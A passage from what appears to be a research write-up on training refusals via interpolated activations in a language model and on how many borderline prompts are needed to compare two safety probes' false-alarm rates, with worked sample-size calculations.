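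To train refusals instead, the researcher inserts each point at its layer and trains the model to give a chosen reply. Someone has to decide whether that reply should be a refusal, a partial answer or a full one, and the mixing weight is a poor substitute for that judgement. The researcher then tests the model on ordinary text with no intervention.

If the interpolated points beat all the controls except boundary pairs, they are useful when writing prompts is too expensive. They may still not resemble real borderline cases, because mixing activations can improve the tilt of a probe's boundary even if the mixed points don't resemble such cases. The comparisons of activations, replies and probe scores are needed to tell whether the improvement comes from resemblance or only from the better tilt.

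### How many prompts the test needs

Suppose one probe has a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent on harmless borderline prompts and another has 15 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, with different prompts for each probe, the number of prompts per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900

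The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a two-sided 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. With only 100 prompts per group, the researcher could reliably detect a fall from 20 to about 7 per cent, but would miss a fall to 15 per cent about 85 times in 100. Sampling more replies to the same prompts wouldn't help, because a probe that reads the prompt gives each prompt a single score.

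Testing both probes on the same prompts takes fewer prompts, since only those on which the probes disagree affect the comparison. About 310 prompts are enough if the probes disagree on 10 per cent of them, and about 470 if they disagree on 15 per cent. Even 310 is a lot for one model, since Jordan found at most 144 movable prompts among 7,664 candidates. At that rate, finding 310 movable prompts would take about 16,500 candidates, before removing any with refusal rates far from one half.
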